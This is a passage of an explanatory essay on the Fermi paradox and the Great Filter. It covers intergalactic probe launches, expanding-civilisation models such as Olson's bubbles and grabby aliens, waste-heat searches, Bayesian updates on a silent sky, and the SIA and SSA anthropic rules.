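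They allow two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 0.99c, where a collision with a speck of dust could destroy a probe. Launching all the fusion probes would take six hours of the swarm's power, and the other two options would take less.

The replicator's mass is the most speculative number. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate it by comparison with bacteria and acorns, which also assemble large structures from small beginnings. But their conclusion hardly depends on it. Even with a 500-tonne replicator, the size of a design from 1980, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's power, still a very short time compared with the age of a galaxy.

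The speed is less certain. Braking from 0.8c with a fission rocket would require a probe of about 32 million tonnes, even for a 30-gram replicator. If no one can do better than fission, frontiers would move at about half light speed and we could see 87.5% of expanding civilisations before they arrived. With fusion, we could see about half. The selection effect hides most of them only if they can brake from higher speeds, perhaps with antimatter or a magnetic sail that pushes against the magnetic field of the galaxy they are entering.

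Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. The total is about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half light speed, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 0.99c. These figures make one reply to Hart's argument about civilisations in our own Galaxy, that the Galaxy happened to contain none, much less convincing, because we would also have to explain why nobody came from millions of other galaxies.

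### Olson's bubbles

The physicist S. Jay Olson treats expanding civilisations like bubbles in boiling water, which start in random places, grow as spheres and merge until no water is left. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, adapts equations that cosmologists use for similar bubbles in the early universe. The fraction of space still unoccupied at time t is

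g(t) = e^(−K(t))

K is the expected number of frontiers that would have reached a given place by then. To calculate it, we take each earlier moment, multiply the rate at which expanding civilisations began by the volume from which their frontiers could have arrived, and add up the results.

Because that volume is proportional to v³, civilisations that expand ten times faster can be a thousand times rarer and still fill space equally quickly. But faster civilisations are much harder to see. From the fractions above, we should expect to see K × ((c/v)³ − 1) expanding civilisations. If K is 1, that is 999 civilisations at 0.1c, seven at 0.5c, 0.4 at 0.9c and 0.03 at 0.99c.

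Expansion is even harder to see if there is a delay between the arrival of probes and any visible change. In one of Olson's examples, probes travel at 0.94c and take 800 million years to transform what they reach. The universe is now 98.8% occupied, but the occupied regions are visible from only 2.5% of the unoccupied space. In another example, probes travel at 0.5c and the delay is 100 million years. The universe is now 88% occupied, and observers almost everywhere can see the expansion.

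These examples use arbitrary rates. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion of life*, estimates the rate from when humans appeared. If expanding civilisations were very common, they would have filled the universe long ago, and most human-stage civilisations would have arisen before then, making us unusually late. He considers three cases, in which we arrived at the average time for a human-stage civilisation, one standard deviation late, or two. He combines these with nine speeds and three histories of how often life arises, giving 81 scenarios.

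The table shows how many expanding civilisations we should expect to see with perfect telescopes, using the history without galaxy-wide catastrophes. The second column follows from his figures and the formula for K.

| When humans arrived | Universe occupied now | Visible at 0.1c | Visible at 0.5c | Visible at 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | about 3% | 35 | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| One standard deviation late | about 36% | 450 | 3.2 | 0.17 |
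| Two standard deviations late | about 82% | 1,700 | 12 | 0.61 |

In every scenario with an expansion speed of 0.9c, we should expect to see fewer than one civilisation. In scenarios where we should expect to see some, the nearest is usually at least 250 million light years away. We would be more likely to find a cluster of occupied galaxies than a single one, because most visible civilisations would have begun further away and spread towards us. Assuming frequent gamma-ray bursts in the past makes only a modest difference.

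Olson assumes that a civilisation able to settle a whole galaxy is likely to continue to others. He would have to revise his conclusions if only one in a thousand did so. He argues that such a civilisation has already shown that it can travel and wants more resources, so it would need a new reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy. The expansion could also be unplanned, since he includes an accident with AI among its possible causes.

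Kipping thinks models like this one make more assumptions than they need. His model includes only a speed, a constant rate at which expanding civilisations begin in each galaxy, and a date before which none can begin. If they could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at 0.1c, one expanding civilisation for every million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one for every billion galaxies would be enough. Filling 99.9% of the universe instead of half would take only ten times as many.

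The Galaxy could still contain thousands of quiet civilisations if almost none of them ever expand.

### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate how common loud and quiet civilisations are. They call expanding civilisations "grabby", and assume that all of them spread at the same speed, visibly change what they occupy, stop others from arising there and never die out. Their model has three parameters, each estimated from a different observation.

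One parameter of the model is a power, k. The chance that a grabby civilisation has begun in a given region by time t is proportional to t^k, as it would be if evolution had to pass through several hard steps. The model's middle estimate for k, based on the timing of events on Earth, is 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

Another is the timescale, which determines how common grabby civilisations are at any given date. They estimate it by treating the present as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. They argue that our date can be used this way even if humanity never expands, just as you could judge a strange planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

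The last is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues infer from the empty sky. Their simulations suggest that grabby civilisations occupy 40–50% of the universe today. At 45%, K is about 0.6. The simple formula then gives only a 1.5% chance of seeing none if they expand at half the speed of light, but about an 80% chance if they expand at 0.9c. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

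In the grabby civilisations model, each grabby civilisation eventually controls an estimated 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. If our descendants become grabby, the model's estimate is that they will meet another such civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The model also offers a reason why humans appeared so early in the universe's history, which is that grabby civilisations will later fill the space where others could have arisen.

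Their conclusion about quiet civilisations comes from assuming that grabby civilisations begin as human-stage ones. If p is the chance of making that transition, there are 1/p human-stage civilisations for every grabby one. Hanson and colleagues calculate how large 1/p must be before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in various places:

| Where we hope to find one | Human-stage civilisations needed per grabby one |
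|---|---|
| Anywhere, if its light from when it was active is reaching us now | over 1,000 |
| In our Galaxy, at any time in the past | over 10,000 |
| In our Galaxy, active now | over 10 million |

These figures are based on their middle estimate for k, a lifetime of a million years for quiet civilisations, and expansion at close to light speed for grabby ones. If grabby civilisations expanded at half light speed, the figures would be four to eight times smaller.

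The second row follows roughly from the sizes of galaxies. The Milky Way has as many stars as about 1,000 average galaxies, so a grabby civilisation that ends up with 10 million average galaxies has the equivalent of 10,000 Milky Ways. If each of those produced one human-stage civilisation, only one in 10,000 can have become grabby. The third row is far larger because only about one in a thousand of the Galaxy's past civilisations would still be active.

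Optimism about our future therefore conflicts with optimism about finding anyone else. In a Twitter poll run by one of the team, the median answer implied that humanity has about a 40% chance of becoming grabby. If that chance were typical, we would probably be the only civilisation our Galaxy has ever produced. If the Galaxy has produced ten others, the chance of a human-stage civilisation becoming grabby is probably less than one in 100,000.

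The limits on np lead to a similar conflict, without our having to estimate the power or the timescale. At half light speed, np is at most about 3.4, so if one human-stage civilisation in ten expands, we should expect no more than 34 human-stage civilisations in our past light cone. At 0.99c, that limit rises to about 1,000, which is still very few because our past light cone includes part of the history of billions of galaxies.

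### Objections to the model

Kipping objects that the model depends on hard steps, an idea that Mills and colleagues have challenged. If there were few or no hard steps, we would have less reason to think that we are early, and less need for grabby aliens to explain it. Hanson and colleagues reply that the usual alternative explanation for our earliness, that planets of small stars are uninhabitable, works only if advanced life has to follow a path like Earth's. But their own estimate of the number of hard steps also comes from Earth's history.

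Hanson and colleagues' estimate that 40–50% of the universe is occupied assumes that grabby civilisations exist and that we are a typical example of how they begin. A universe with no expanding civilisations would look the same to us, and Olson makes this point about his own scenarios too. Hanson and colleagues use the empty sky to infer that expansion is fast. This makes their model consistent with what we see, but the empty sky can't also be evidence that anyone is expanding.

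The assumption that all civilisations expand at the same speed is more important than it looks. If most expanded at 0.99c but some expanded at 0.1c, the slow ones would be visible for a very long time before they arrived, so even a few would make an empty sky unlikely. Olson's 2014 paper includes an example in which civilisations expanding at 0.01c are 100,000 times as common as those expanding at 0.5c, and the slow ones quickly become visible from almost everywhere.

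An explanation based on speed therefore has to apply to nearly every expanding civilisation. Hart raised the same problem for explanations based on alien behaviour. Hanson and colleagues can reply that competition favours the fastest, and that all civilisations eventually reach the same physical limits. That would explain why frontiers expand at similar speeds, but those speeds would also have to be high, and we don't know the physical limits on braking.

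Expansion might also leave gaps. Kipping describes models of this, which go back to a 1998 paper by Geoffrey Landis. If many colonies never send out colonies of their own, the spread can stall in some directions and leave large empty regions, and we might live in one. Later versions include the motion of stars and the fact that some worlds may attract settlers less than others. This could explain why nobody is here, but the settled regions around the gap should still be visible if their inhabitants change them much. Kipping also doubts that machines would be so selective, since they don't need habitable planets.

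### Searching for waste heat

A swarm of solar collectors orbiting a star at about the Earth's distance from the Sun would block visible light and glow in the infrared from its waste heat. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) gives the swarm's temperature as 200–400 kelvin, with its emission brightest at wavelengths of about 10–20 micrometres. If a civilisation built these swarms throughout a galaxy, the whole galaxy would look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared.

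Ellery reports that astronomers have searched for such stars in data from two infrared space telescopes, IRAS and ISO, and found none. The main difficulty is that dust around young stars and red giants also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as heat, so an unusually warm star is only a candidate until someone has ruled out dust. Ellery suggests also looking for oddly shaped objects passing in front of the same star, since two independent signs would be harder to explain naturally.

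Searches of whole galaxies are more relevant to expanding civilisations. According to Olson, the largest when he wrote was one that Roger Griffith and colleagues published in 2015. It was sensitive to waste heat from about 100,000 nearby galaxies, including dwarf galaxies, and they found no civilisation in any of them.

If galaxies were independent, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 100,000 contain such a civilisation. But an expanding civilisation would occupy whole groups of neighbouring galaxies, so 100,000 galaxies in one part of the universe are much less informative than 100,000 scattered at random. A better question is whether any frontier should have entered the region that Griffith and colleagues searched.

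At the average density of galaxies that Kipping uses, 100,000 of them would fill a sphere with a radius of about 440 million light years. Olson calculates that, for expansion at half light speed, we would need to look out to 810 million light years to expect to see one civilisation if we arrived two standard deviations later than average, and to 2.3 billion if we arrived one standard deviation later. If we arrived at the average time, we should not expect to see one at any distance. Finding nothing nearby is therefore unsurprising in all three cases.

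The result does count against slow expansion. If we are two standard deviations late and frontiers move at 0.1c, we should expect an expanding civilisation within 89 million light years. Olson thinks the search has probably ruled out scenarios like this, if it was thorough enough.

### Occupation we might not notice

All these calculations assume that an expanding civilisation visibly changes the regions it occupies and prevents civilisations like ours from arising there. Either assumption could be wrong, and the two errors would shift the results in opposite directions.

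If expanding civilisations prevent others from arising but can't be seen from a distance, everyone who has not been overrun sees an empty sky, whatever the speed of expansion. We then can't infer from the empty sky how many such civilisations there are. If they instead visibly rebuild the stars around them but leave inhabited planets alone, we could exist in the middle of their territory, so no selection effect would hide them. With np equal to 10, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.0045% at any speed of expansion. Leaving inhabited planets alone therefore explains the silence only if these civilisations also hide or leave few traces.

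The zoo hypothesis is that aliens are deliberately leaving us alone. Hanson and colleagues exclude it by assumption. Kipping notes the argument that it would require a single culture across the Galaxy, which is hard to maintain when messages take tens of thousands of years to cross the Galaxy. The hypothesis is more plausible if one civilisation got here first and programmed its probes to protect inhabited planets, but the probes would have to follow those instructions for millions or billions of years.

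Civilisations may also stay hidden for less organised reasons. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that species which advertise themselves may tend to get wiped out, leaving the discreet ones. Intelligent species might also keep quiet because they fear this, whether or not the danger is real. These ideas explain an absence of radio signals better than an absence of occupied galaxies, because a civilisation can switch off a transmitter but can't easily hide the heat from billions of stars. If hunters wipe out the conspicuous species, they must also operate over enormous distances without being seen.

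Machines might spread without using much energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of visible galaxy-spanning civilisations shows only that loud expansion is rare or absent, and that quiet machine expansion could still be happening. This is possible, but any group of machines that began to use more energy would become visible and could outgrow its neighbours. Expansion would stay quiet only if every group kept its energy use low, or if the quiet groups stopped any that did not.

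Civilisations that send probes of this kind would count as quiet here, because nobody could see the probes from afar. A low p therefore need not mean that human-stage civilisations die, since they might survive, or even travel widely, without changing their surroundings much.

Occupied regions might also look only slightly different from unoccupied ones. Hanson and colleagues point out that our failure to notice any would then not imply that civilisations expand quickly. If they expand more slowly, the sky should contain many occupied regions with circular edges, and astronomers could search for long, faint arcs where the appearance of galaxies changes.

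If probes have spread quietly, some may have reached the solar system. Ellery thinks they would mine asteroids, but that we would struggle to distinguish the results from natural processes. He considers the Moon a better place to look, because probes could build nuclear reactors there from local materials that would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. An artefact would be much stronger evidence than an odd ratio, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* mentions a proposal by Davies and Wagner to search for one in images from lunar spacecraft. Finding nothing would rule out only objects on the surface that are large enough to see, and Ellery thinks probes might have buried theirs.

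## Locating the filter from silence alone

A short detection window can explain why we have heard no signals, but not why nobody has visibly occupied our surroundings. The window in Garrett's formula affects only how many civilisations we could detect by their signals. Hanson's Great Filter concerns "expanding lasting life", and a civilisation could pass it without ever using radio.

Suppose that 1,000 human-stage civilisations have arisen in the Galaxy, at a steady rate over 10 billion years, and that each was detectable by radio for 100 years. The expected number of their signals crossing the Earth now would be 0.00001, so we should expect to hear nothing. If one in ten also went on to expand, we should expect 100 expanding civilisations, nearly all of them old enough to have crossed the Galaxy. The chance that there were none would be e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. Cutting the radio window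 to 20 years would make signals even scarcer but would not change the chance that no civilisation expanded.

The idea that civilisations fall radio-silent therefore resolves the puzzle only if almost no civilisation ever expands. Even then, the filter remains in its last step, from advanced civilisation to visible expansion. Hanson has remarked that the less likely an advanced civilisation is to become visible, the larger that step must be. Failing it need not involve a disaster, since a civilisation that stays at home also fails it.

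### Whether one exception is enough

Hart objected that a single exception to an explanation of this kind would fill the Galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues similarly say that self-destruction would do little to explain the silence if it stopped only 99% of civilisations. Out of 1,000 civilisations, ten would still expand on average, and the chance that none did would be 0.005%. That chance would be 37% if 99.9% failed, and 90% if 99.99% failed.

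These figures assume that civilisations succeed or fail independently, but civilisations might share an obstacle. Suppose we give 10% credence to something that stops every civilisation from expanding, and think that otherwise each has a 1% chance of expanding. If we are sure that 1,000 civilisations have arisen, silence should raise our credence in the obstacle from 10% to 99.96%. The exception argument can't lower the probability of silence below the 10% we initially gave to the obstacle.

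Haqq-Misra and colleagues list obstacles that might be universal, including the cost of settlement, the difficulty of governing over very long periods, genetic decline and physical limits on travel. Most of these look avoidable. Colonies can govern themselves, machines would not suffer genetic decline, and a civilisation with a million more years to grow may easily afford a cost that would ruin a younger one. A physical limit on travel would apply to every civilisation. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations suggest that even travel between galaxies is possible, but nobody has built a self-replicating probe.

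A dangerous technology could also be a shared obstacle. Bostrom says that virtually every advanced civilisation must discover it and that the discovery must almost always lead to disaster. Sotos (2018) proposes biotechnology as a candidate in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He argues that any evolved species will have something like genes and will want to cure genetic disease, and that the knowledge needed to cure such diseases can also be used to cause them.

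In his model, E is the number of people or groups able to end a civilisation, and P is the chance per year that any one of them does so. The chance that the civilisation is still communicating after y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

If E is a million and P is one in a billion, the yearly risk is about 0.001, which halves the number of surviving civilisations roughly every 700 years. After 80 halvings, or 56,000 years, only one in 10^24 is left. Sotos takes 10^24 to be about the number of stars in the visible universe, so a modest yearly risk seems enough to account for the whole filter. To suggest how large E could become, he counted about 180,000 people who had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms today.

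The tiny surviving fraction depends on every civilisation facing the same risk for tens of thousands of years. Sotos says that allowing P to vary around its average would only shorten lifetimes. That is true if P varies between people within a civilisation, because one person determined to cause a disaster is enough. If P varies between civilisations, the safest ones soon make up nearly all the survivors. Suppose one civilisation in a million cuts its yearly risk to one in a million. About 95% of these would survive for 56,000 years, so about one in a million of all civilisations would be left, instead of one in 10^24.

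A civilisation can also escape by colonising. Sotos treats each settled planet as a separate civilisation with its own risk. If each planet has a yearly risk of 0.001 but founds a colony every 500 years on average, colonies appear twice as fast as they die, and a line of colonies that starts from one planet has a 50% chance of never dying out. The outcome then depends on how long a civilisation must survive before it founds its first colony. If that takes 500 years from when the danger begins, 61% of civilisations will survive long enough. For the risk to stop all but one in 10^10, founding the first colony would have to take about 23,000 years.

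Sotos recognises that colonisation might get around his limit. He discounts rapid colonisation partly because the Galaxy is visibly not full, but this is circular, because his model is supposed to explain that fact.

### Four explanations of an empty sky

We can compare explanations of the silence by how likely each one makes it. We give each of four hypotheses about our past light cone a credence of 25%. As before, n is the expected number of human-stage civilisations and p is the chance that one becomes an expanding civilisation, so the chance that no expanding civilisation has begun is e^(−np).

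| Hypothesis | n | p | Chance of silence | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare civilisations | 0.01 | 0.9 | 99% | 35% |
| Common and expanding | 1,000 | 0.9 | about 10^(−391) | 0% |
| Common and destroyed | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 90% | 32% |
| Common, surviving and quiet | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 90% | 32% |

The starting credences are equal, so the last column is each hypothesis's chance of silence divided by the sum of all four chances. The values of n and p are arbitrary and only illustrative. The table also omits any evidence from our own existence, which depends on whether we use the self-indication or self-sampling assumption.

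Silence eliminates the second hypothesis. Under it, we should expect to see about 27 expanding civilisations even after correcting for expansion at 0.99c. But silence hardly distinguishes the other three. It favours rare civilisations over common, doomed ones by only 1.1 to 1, and it can't separate the last two because they have the same n and p. To tell whether civilisations die or live quietly, we would need another kind of evidence, such as ruins or faint signs of a living civilisation.

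Changing the starting credences shows the same pattern. Each entry below gives the four hypotheses in the order of the table above.

| Credence before silence | Credence after silence |
|---|---|
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 35%, 0%, 32%, 32% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 79%, 0%, 10%, 10% |
| 10%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 15%, 0%, 42%, 42% |
| 25%, 25%, 37.5%, 12.5% | 35%, 0%, 48%, 16% |

In the first row, someone who was almost certain that civilisations are common and expand ends up with the same beliefs as someone who started with equal credences. In the last row, destruction is three times as likely as quiet survival both before and after we look at the sky.

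If all the hypotheses start with equal credence, the average chance that a human-stage civilisation expands falls from 45% to 32% after we observe a silent sky. That is bad news for anyone who hopes humanity will expand, but credence in "common and destroyed" rises only from 25% to 32%.

The table favours the two quiet hypotheses by giving them a value of p that already fits the silence. Someone who believes that civilisations are common but doesn't know p has to spread credence over its possible values, and the result depends on how much credence they give to very small ones. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of silence with 1,000 civilisations is only 0.1%, and silence favours rare civilisations by about 1,000 to 1. If p is equally likely to be in any order of magnitude from one in a million to one, the chance of silence is 46%, and silence favours rare civilisations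 by only about 2 to 1.

### Uncertainty about the origin of life

The early steps raise the same problem, and Sandberg and colleagues think very small values are much more plausible there. The first living thing might have needed a long chain of molecules in the right order, and nobody knows how long the chain had to be or how many orders would have worked. We also don't know whether life could have started anywhere in an ocean or only in thin films of the right chemicals, which alone makes a difference of about 20 orders of magnitude.

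They describe the rate at which life starts with a bell curve over orders of magnitude. It is centred on one origin per habitable planet and has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Combined with narrower ranges for the other Drake factors, this gives an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, but also a 52% chance that we are alone in it. They then update on several kinds of silence:

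| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisations around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The lack of settlement changes the answer far more than searches of nearby stars, which barely affect it. The fourth row falls in between because it assumes only a 50% chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible, and a 1% chance that a given civilisation becomes one.

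Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us. Depending on the evidence, their median estimate of the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of 7 to 10^37, while their median estimate of L falls by a factor of at most about two.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose the chance that a planet reaches humanity's stage could be anything from 1 to 10^(−100), and the chance that a civilization at that stage goes on to expand could be anything from 1 to 10^(−7), with every order of magnitude equally likely. Silence from 10 billion planets implies that the product of these chances is below about 10^(−10). This lowers our typical estimate of the first chance by a factor of about 1,700, but of the second by only about 10%, because most values of the first were already small enough to explain the silence whatever the second was. If we swapped the two ranges,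 silence would mainly lower our estimate of the second chance instead.

Sandberg and colleagues say that their conclusion could change if uncertainty about the early steps spanned less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the fraction of civilisations that become detectable were radically uncertain. The second condition is more troubling because their Drake equation has no factor for the chance of expansion. Their settlement calculation depends on how often civilisations appear, and L cancels out. The median of L stays at a million years however empty the Galaxy is, so this calculation could not have revealed a late filter in L.

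Their conclusion still seems reasonable if there is no universal obstacle. Chemistry could easily make the origin of life a one in 10^50 event, but it is hard to see why one civilisation in 10^50 would expand when all the others did not. A universal obstacle, however, would stop them all. Suppose we give such an obstacle 10% credence and think civilisations are 52% likely to be rare. If the sky would be silent without an obstacle only when civilisations are rare, silence raises our credence in the obstacle to about 18%. For someone already sure that civilisations are common, it rose to 99.96%.

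In a later set of answers to questions about the paper, Sandberg and colleagues warn that a filter in our past does not mean we are safe. If life is rare, the silence is no special reason to expect disaster, but one could still happen.

In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* (2020), Fodor objects that the result depends largely on how Sandberg and colleagues modelled the origin of life. He rebuilt their model and replaced only the distribution for the origin of life, using a range taken from published estimates. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 26% to 0.004%, but the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy barely changed, rising from 47% to 50%. The chance for the Galaxy fell to 6% only when he used his own preferred values, which include life starting on at least 1% of habitable planets.

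Fodor bases that 1% partly on Lineweaver and Davis's estimate, which Spiegel and Turner traced to its prior. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) makes a similar criticism. Lineweaver and Davis assumed that every probability of life between 0 and 1 was equally likely. This seemingly neutral assumption leaves only a 0.1% chance that the probability is below one in 1,000.

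He has a better case when he says a spread of 50 orders of magnitude lacks a clear justification. He also thinks multiplying many factors that can't exceed 1 biases the result towards an empty universe. Multiplying them is correct if a civilisation needs every step, but he is right that discovering another possible route to life should make life seem more likely. A method that counts each new route only as extra uncertainty can make life seem less likely.

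If Fodor's values are right, the case for an early filter is much weaker. His ranges for the origins of life and intelligence together cover only six orders of magnitude, so the difficulty of these early steps could explain little of why nobody has expanded here from any of billions of galaxies. The main explanation would have to be a very small p.

### What finding life would change

Bostrom's argument that microbes on Mars would be bad news also depends on prior beliefs. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested it with three unknown chances. In their notation, r is the chance that a suitable planet develops primitive life, s is the chance that primitive life leads to a civilisation like ours, and q is the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible across the observable universe, which is close to what p means here.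 If none of N planets has produced a visible civilisation, we multiply our credence in each combination of values by

(1 − rsq)^N

and rescale so that the credences add up to one. Finding primitive life on one planet multiplies each credence by a further r, and finding a civilisation like ours multiplies it by rs instead.

They began by treating all values of r, s and q between 0 and 1 as equally likely and independent. Silence then lowers the expected value of q, and finding primitive life lowers it much further, as Bostrom argued. But this prior gives a chance of only 10^(−50) that r is below 10^(−50), which seems far too low. So they tried making every order of magnitude down to 10^(−100) equally likely, and the expected value of q still fell.

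How far a discovery lowers q depends on what we find. With 10^22 planets, their second prior gives an expected q of about 0.42% after silence alone. Finding microbes lowers this only to about 0.35%, because the step from microbes to technology could still be improbable enough to explain the silence. Finding a civilisation at our own stage lowers it to about one in 10^21, because only the last step could then explain the silence.

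Verendel and Häggström's third prior reverses the result. They suppose that universes differ in how readily they produce complexity in general, and take the extreme case in which r, s and q are always equal. Under this prior, finding life raises the expected value of q, because it suggests that we live in a universe that produces complexity more readily. They think perfect correlation is too extreme, but show that the result is still reversed if we mix in a little of the first prior.

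Finding life would greatly raise humanity's chance of expanding, but that chance would still be negligible. With 10^22 planets, silence requires the product of three equal chances to be below about one in 10^22, so each can be at most roughly one in 20 million. Finding life raises the expected q from about one in 5 billion to about one in 43 million.

Surveys of planets around other stars could tell us more than a single discovery. Haqq-Misra and colleagues imagine one space telescope that looks for life on potentially habitable planets and another that looks for technology on them. They estimate how many planets we would have to observe to distinguish four outcomes with 95% confidence:

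| Life on habitable planets | Technology on living planets | Planets needed | Where they would place the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | about 50 | Behind us, or nowhere |
| Common | Rare | about 100 | Shortly before or after our stage |
| Rare | Common | about 300 | At the origin of life |
| Rare | Rare | about 3,000 | Probably behind us, though another could lie ahead |

The largest telescope considered, with a 15-metre mirror, could examine about 60 such planets. Its results might also help locate the filter among the early steps. If planets with only a thin layer of microbial life greatly outnumbered those with a rich, oxygen-producing biosphere, much of the filter would probably lie between those two stages.

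We would learn much less about technology than about life from a small survey. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that if 60 planets showed no sign of either, at most 64% of planets with life could have visible technology. But this assumes that life exists on 5% of planets, the highest figure consistent with the survey. If life is rarer, the 60 planets might include none with life, and we would then learn nothing from the survey about how often life leads to technology.

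The second row of their table would worry people most, but it is also the hardest to interpret. They acknowledge that advanced civilisations might blend into their surroundings, or that the Galaxy might only recently have become suitable for them, as Annis proposed. A simpler difficulty is that technology may be visible only briefly. Suppose every living planet has life for 5 billion years and eventually produces a civilisation whose technology is visible for a million of them. At any time, only one living planet in 5,000 would show signs of technology, and we would have to examine about 15,000 for a 95% chance of finding one that did. If a survey found life on 100 planets and technology on none, we still couldn't tell whether intelligence hardly ever evolves or whether it evolves on every living planet and remains visible for a million years.

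## Adding the fact that we exist

A silent sky is about equally likely whether civilisations are very rare or common but almost never expand. Our existence might help us choose between these explanations, because someone like us is more likely to exist if there are more civilisations. But we could never have observed a universe without observers, so it's unclear how much we can learn from our existence. The two main rules for working this out can give answers that differ by a factor of millions.

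### Two rules and a coin toss

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, the machine creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this but not your room number. The example is adapted from one that Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, attributes to the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom.

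Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a hypothesis gains credence in proportion to the number of observers it contains who could be you. Tails creates 100 times as many of these observers as heads, so you should be 99% confident of tails. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in some reference class, the set of observers you compare yourself with. Whichever way the coin landed, everyone in the class has woken up in a room without knowing its number, so you have learned nothing about the coin and your credence in tails stays at 50%.

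You then learn that you are in room 7. Under SIA, your credence in tails falls to 50%, because exactly one person is in room 7 either way. Under SSA, it falls to 1%, because you had a one in ten chance of being in room 7 if the coin landed heads and one in 1,000 if it landed tails. The SSA result assumes that the reference class includes everyone the machine created. If it includes only the people in the first ten rooms, the chance of being in room 7 is one in ten either way, and your credence stays at 50%.

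Replacing room numbers with order of birth gives the doomsday argument. About 109 billion people have been born so far. If trillions more follow, we are unusually early, so SSA favours a smaller total when the reference class includes everyone who will ever live. SIA cancels this shift, as it did in the coin toss, because a larger population also gives you more chances to exist. This was part of SIA's appeal to Hanson, who explains in *Very Bad News* that he had adopted it and that it blocks the doomsday argument.

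### Why SIA points to a late filter

SIA turned out to support a different kind of doomsday argument, which Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, illustrated with three imaginary worlds. Each has three planets and three stages of development: simple life, a civilisation like ours, and expansion across space. One planet reaches the last stage in every world, but the other two fail at a different point:

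| Where the other two planets fail | Planets with simple life | Planets at our stage | Planets that expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between life and civilisation | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the worlds start out equally likely and each occupied stage contains the same number of observers, SIA gives them odds of 3 to 5 to 7. Knowing that we are at the middle stage changes the odds to 1 to 1 to 3, so our credence that the filter lies ahead rises from an initial 33% to 60%. *SIA doomsday* notes that with a realistic number of planets, the 3 in these last odds would be enormous.

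We can apply the same reasoning to n, the expected number of human-stage civilisations, and p, the chance that one of them expands. SIA multiplies the chance of silence, e^(−np), by the number of civilisations that could be ours, so the weight it gives to a hypothesis is

n × e^(−np)

Compare two hypotheses that make silence equally likely:

| Hypothesis | n | p | Chance of silence | SIA weight |
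|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 1 | 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| Late filter | 1 million | 1 in a million | 37% | 370,000 |

SIA favours the late filter by a million to one. Someone who initially gave it one chance in 1,000 would end up 99.9% sure of it.

For a given p, the weight is greatest when n is 1/p. SIA therefore favours about as many civilisations as silence allows, and a smaller p allows more. If n is equally likely to be in any order of magnitude over a very wide range, we can add up the weights:

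∫ n e^(−np) dn/n = 1/p

Each possible value of p then gains credence in proportion to 1/p.

The shift can overcome extreme initial confidence. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) considers someone who gives only one chance in a billion to half the filter lying ahead, and otherwise expects at most one order of magnitude of it to lie ahead. According to a passage that Xu quotes, this person would be fairly confident in the large future filter after applying SIA. Hanson estimates the whole filter at one in 10^22. If half of it lies ahead, about 10^11 stars have produced a human-stage civilisation. If only one order of magnitude lies ahead, about ten have. SIA therefore favours the large future filter by 10 billion to one, which turns initial odds of one in a billion into ten to one in favour.

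The self-indication assumption (SIA) would give negligible probability to one of the four explanations for an empty sky, that civilisations are rare. But neither SIA nor the silence can help us tell whether civilisations destroy themselves or survive quietly.

*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises and then withdraws the objection that the number of other planets with civilisations shouldn't matter, since we know we are on Earth and there is only one Earth nearby either way. The objection wrongly takes for granted that Earth has observers. If life appears on only one of four planets under an early filter but on all four under a late filter, the chance of life on Earth is 25% under the early filter and 100% under the late one. Finding life here then favours the late filter by four to one.

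SIA therefore treats the Earth as if someone had picked it before life began. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* made the same disputed assumption in its treatment of life's early start.

### What SSA implies

Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If it contains only human-stage observers, we compare hypotheses by the fraction of those observers who see an empty sky. That fraction is the same for the two hypotheses in the table above, because np is 1 in both. SSA then gives no reason to prefer the late filter, despite its million civilisations.

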